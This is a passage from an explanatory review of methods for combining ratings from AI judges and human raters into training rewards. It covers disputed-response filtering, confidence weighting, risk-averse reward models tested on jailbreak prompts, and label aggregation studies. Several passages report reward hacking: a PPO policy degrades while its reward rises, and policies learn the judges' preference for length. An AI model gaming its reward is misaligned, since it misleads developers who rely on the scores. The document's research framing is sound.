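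The second change removes disputed responses from training. A response is disputed if the judges' ratings differ by more than a chosen fraction of the scale. With a threshold of 0.30, that means more than 1.2 points. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt, then makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The researchers replace a disputed response's reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group, so the disputed response has no influence on the policy.

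The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not been post-trained. It trained for 100 steps with no KL penalty, writing eight responses to each of eight prompts at every step. The researchers trained separate policies on medical and science prompts, first with each of five judges alone and then with two pairs of judges. Gemini doesn't expose its probabilities, so the pair that included it used whole-number ratings.

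The table gives the scores out of 100. HealthBench grades medical answers against rubrics, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 29.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 33.9 | 40.0 |
| Best of the five single judges | 33.9 | 40.6 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 30.7 | 36.3 |
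| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean with disputed responses dropped | 34.7 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence-weighted | 33.0 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted, with disputed responses dropped | 36.4 | 41.2 |

Neither averaging nor confidence weighting alone beat the best single judge, but the full method beat it by 2.5 points on HealthBench. Because GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, the researchers had another company's model regrade the answers. The full method still came first, 2.3 points ahead of DeepSeek alone. On GPQA Diamond, its lead was not statistically significant over five training runs.

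### Which part of the method helped

Liu and colleagues say the most important part of their method is dropping disputed responses, which added 4.0 points for one pair of judges and 3.4 for the other. But in another test, GPT-4o mini alone supplied the reward and the second judge only helped identify disputes. Dropping disputed responses then raised the score only from 33.9 to 34.2, which suggests that the filter does little without the combined reward.

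The confidence weights seemed to matter too. With disputed responses dropped, replacing whole-number ratings with confidence-weighted expected ratings raised the score from 29.5 to 36.4. On a subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 33.6 with inverse-variance weights, 21.4 with weights based on each judge's highest probability, and 19.8 when only the judge with the highest probability was used. The last two scores were below the untrained model's 26.6. The gap between methods is surprisingly large, since they differ only in how they combine two ratings that were already close.

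The results for different thresholds are also erratic. These are for Gemini and DeepSeek on the same subset:

| Threshold | Responses dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 31.4 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 27.3 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 33.0 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 30.1 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 25.1 |

There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% of responses would do harm while dropping 5% helped, so differences between training runs are a more likely explanation. The HealthBench confidence intervals reflect only the choice of prompts and don't account for these differences. The gain of 2.5 points is promising, but confirming it would take repeated training runs.

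The policies also learned habits that the judges rewarded. After training with DeepSeek as the judge, 76% of responses in the subset reached 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. With GPT-4o mini, adding a length penalty shortened the responses and raised the score from 29.6 to 31.4.

Training also lowered scores where mistakes could be most dangerous, even when it raised the average. On 132 HealthBench prompts about medical emergencies, all seven trained policies in the researchers' breakdown scored lower than the untrained model. The best policy overall scored 3.4 points lower.

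### From AI judges to human raters

The calculations would work with human ratings, but human annotators may disagree for different reasons. Liu and colleagues examined 25,600 responses from further training runs with GPT-4o mini and a newer DeepSeek model. GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the disputed cases. In one, the rubric required a clear statement that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o mini still rated it 4.99, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

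This looks mostly like a difference in how strictly the judges use the scale. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a constant difference in strictness would cancel out if the ratings were simply averaged, but the filter can count it as a dispute. Standardising each judge's ratings first would reduce this problem, though it would not resolve real differences of judgement between people. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) standardises the scores from five reward models before taking their mean or minimum.

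Dropping disputed responses is also risky when humans rate harm. Suppose A, B, C and D are four responses to one prompt. B and C have ratings at both ends of the scale, so the filter drops them. A has a reward of -2 and D has a reward of -1, and B and C are assigned the average of the two, -1.5. Training then makes D more likely and A less likely but doesn't discourage B or C. As a result, a response that everyone found moderately harmful becomes less likely relative to one that half the panel called severe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could exclude cases where only one judge notices a safety problem.

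Measuring disagreement by the gap between the highest and lowest ratings works for two judges but not for large panels. With 20 or 30 people, one unusual rating would remove a response, so a developer would need a different measure, such as the share of severe ratings.

Confidence weights have no direct human equivalent. A person who gives a 4 doesn't report how likely they were to give a 3, and the variance across a panel measures disagreement rather than any one person's doubt. Repeated ratings can show how consistent a person is. But in Ghafouri and colleagues' study, less consistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, so giving more weight to consistent annotators would make responses look more harmful overall.

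The cost of human ratings is another obstacle. People can usually rate only a sample of responses before training, whereas an AI judge can rate every response during it. A reward model would have to predict which new responses people would disagree about, and the best classifier in Zhang and colleagues' tests was only moderately good at this.

### Policies trained under different rules

Few studies have trained policies, rather than only reward models, under different aggregation rules, and developers' own reports don't provide these comparisons either. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers handle choices such as aggregation in very different ways and often give partial reasons or none.

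The best-known results on risk-averse rewards come from Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose main experiment tested reward models without training a policy. They collected pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model preferred the harmful response. The risk-averse versions ranked responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted reward. All the models in the table were trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements.

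| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. Both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did until the researchers switched from the mean to the low percentile. For the categorical model, the switch cut the jailbreak rate by more than half without reducing helpfulness accuracy. A policy trained on these rewards might still learn to produce harmful responses that the reward model fails to detect.

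Dorka trained two policies, both from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and with the same distributional reward model. One maximised the expected reward and the other a risk-averse utility. The risk-averse policy's responses had higher predicted rewards between the 5th and 25th percentiles, and about the same average reward. However, Dorka scored the responses with the same reward model used in training, so the result shows that the policy responded to the new objective, but not that people would see fewer bad answers.

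Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on MultiPref in several ways, including with majority labels and with soft labels equal to the share of annotators who preferred each response. They then used each reward model to train a small Llama policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and used a separate reward model to grade the policies.

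Reward models trained on majority and soft labels gave similar results in best-of-N sampling, but the policy trained with the majority-label model quickly got worse during PPO. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving its responses. A likely reason is that a majority label is the same for a three-to-one vote as for a unanimous one, whereas soft labels lead to smaller reward gaps on disputed pairs. Choosing the reward model by its RewardBench score would have led to the worse PPO policy, since the majority-label model scored 75.9% and the soft-label model 71.7%.

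A plain mean-and-variance model also deteriorated during PPO, but a version that was also trained on AI models' rough quality labels for single responses remained stable. In best-of-N sampling with this version, selecting responses by lower quantiles raised the average grader score. However, the grader gives each response a single number, so its scores don't measure whether a minority would object.

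*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on human ratings. In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used Direct Preference Optimization to fine-tune seven language models on the combined ratings. An AI judge that agreed with human experts 85% of the time then scored the toxicity of the models' outputs.

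| Training labels | Change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | -0.242 |
| Mean, rounded to a category | -0.229 |
| Majority vote | -0.158 |
| One rater's rating | -0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | -0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about as well as taking the mean. Majority voting did little better than using a single rater. The mean and the majority vote differed by 0.071, about twice the 0.035 difference between models trained on women's ratings and models trained on men's.

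The amount of training data explains some of these differences. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as taking the mean, and requiring full agreement discards most of the responses. Majority voting may also lose data, since three raters choosing among five categories often all choose differently. The poor result for full agreement is still a reason for caution about strict filters, because a developer who uses one also loses the data. But the experiment measured only average toxicity, so it can't show whether any of the rules reduced responses that a minority would find severely harmful.
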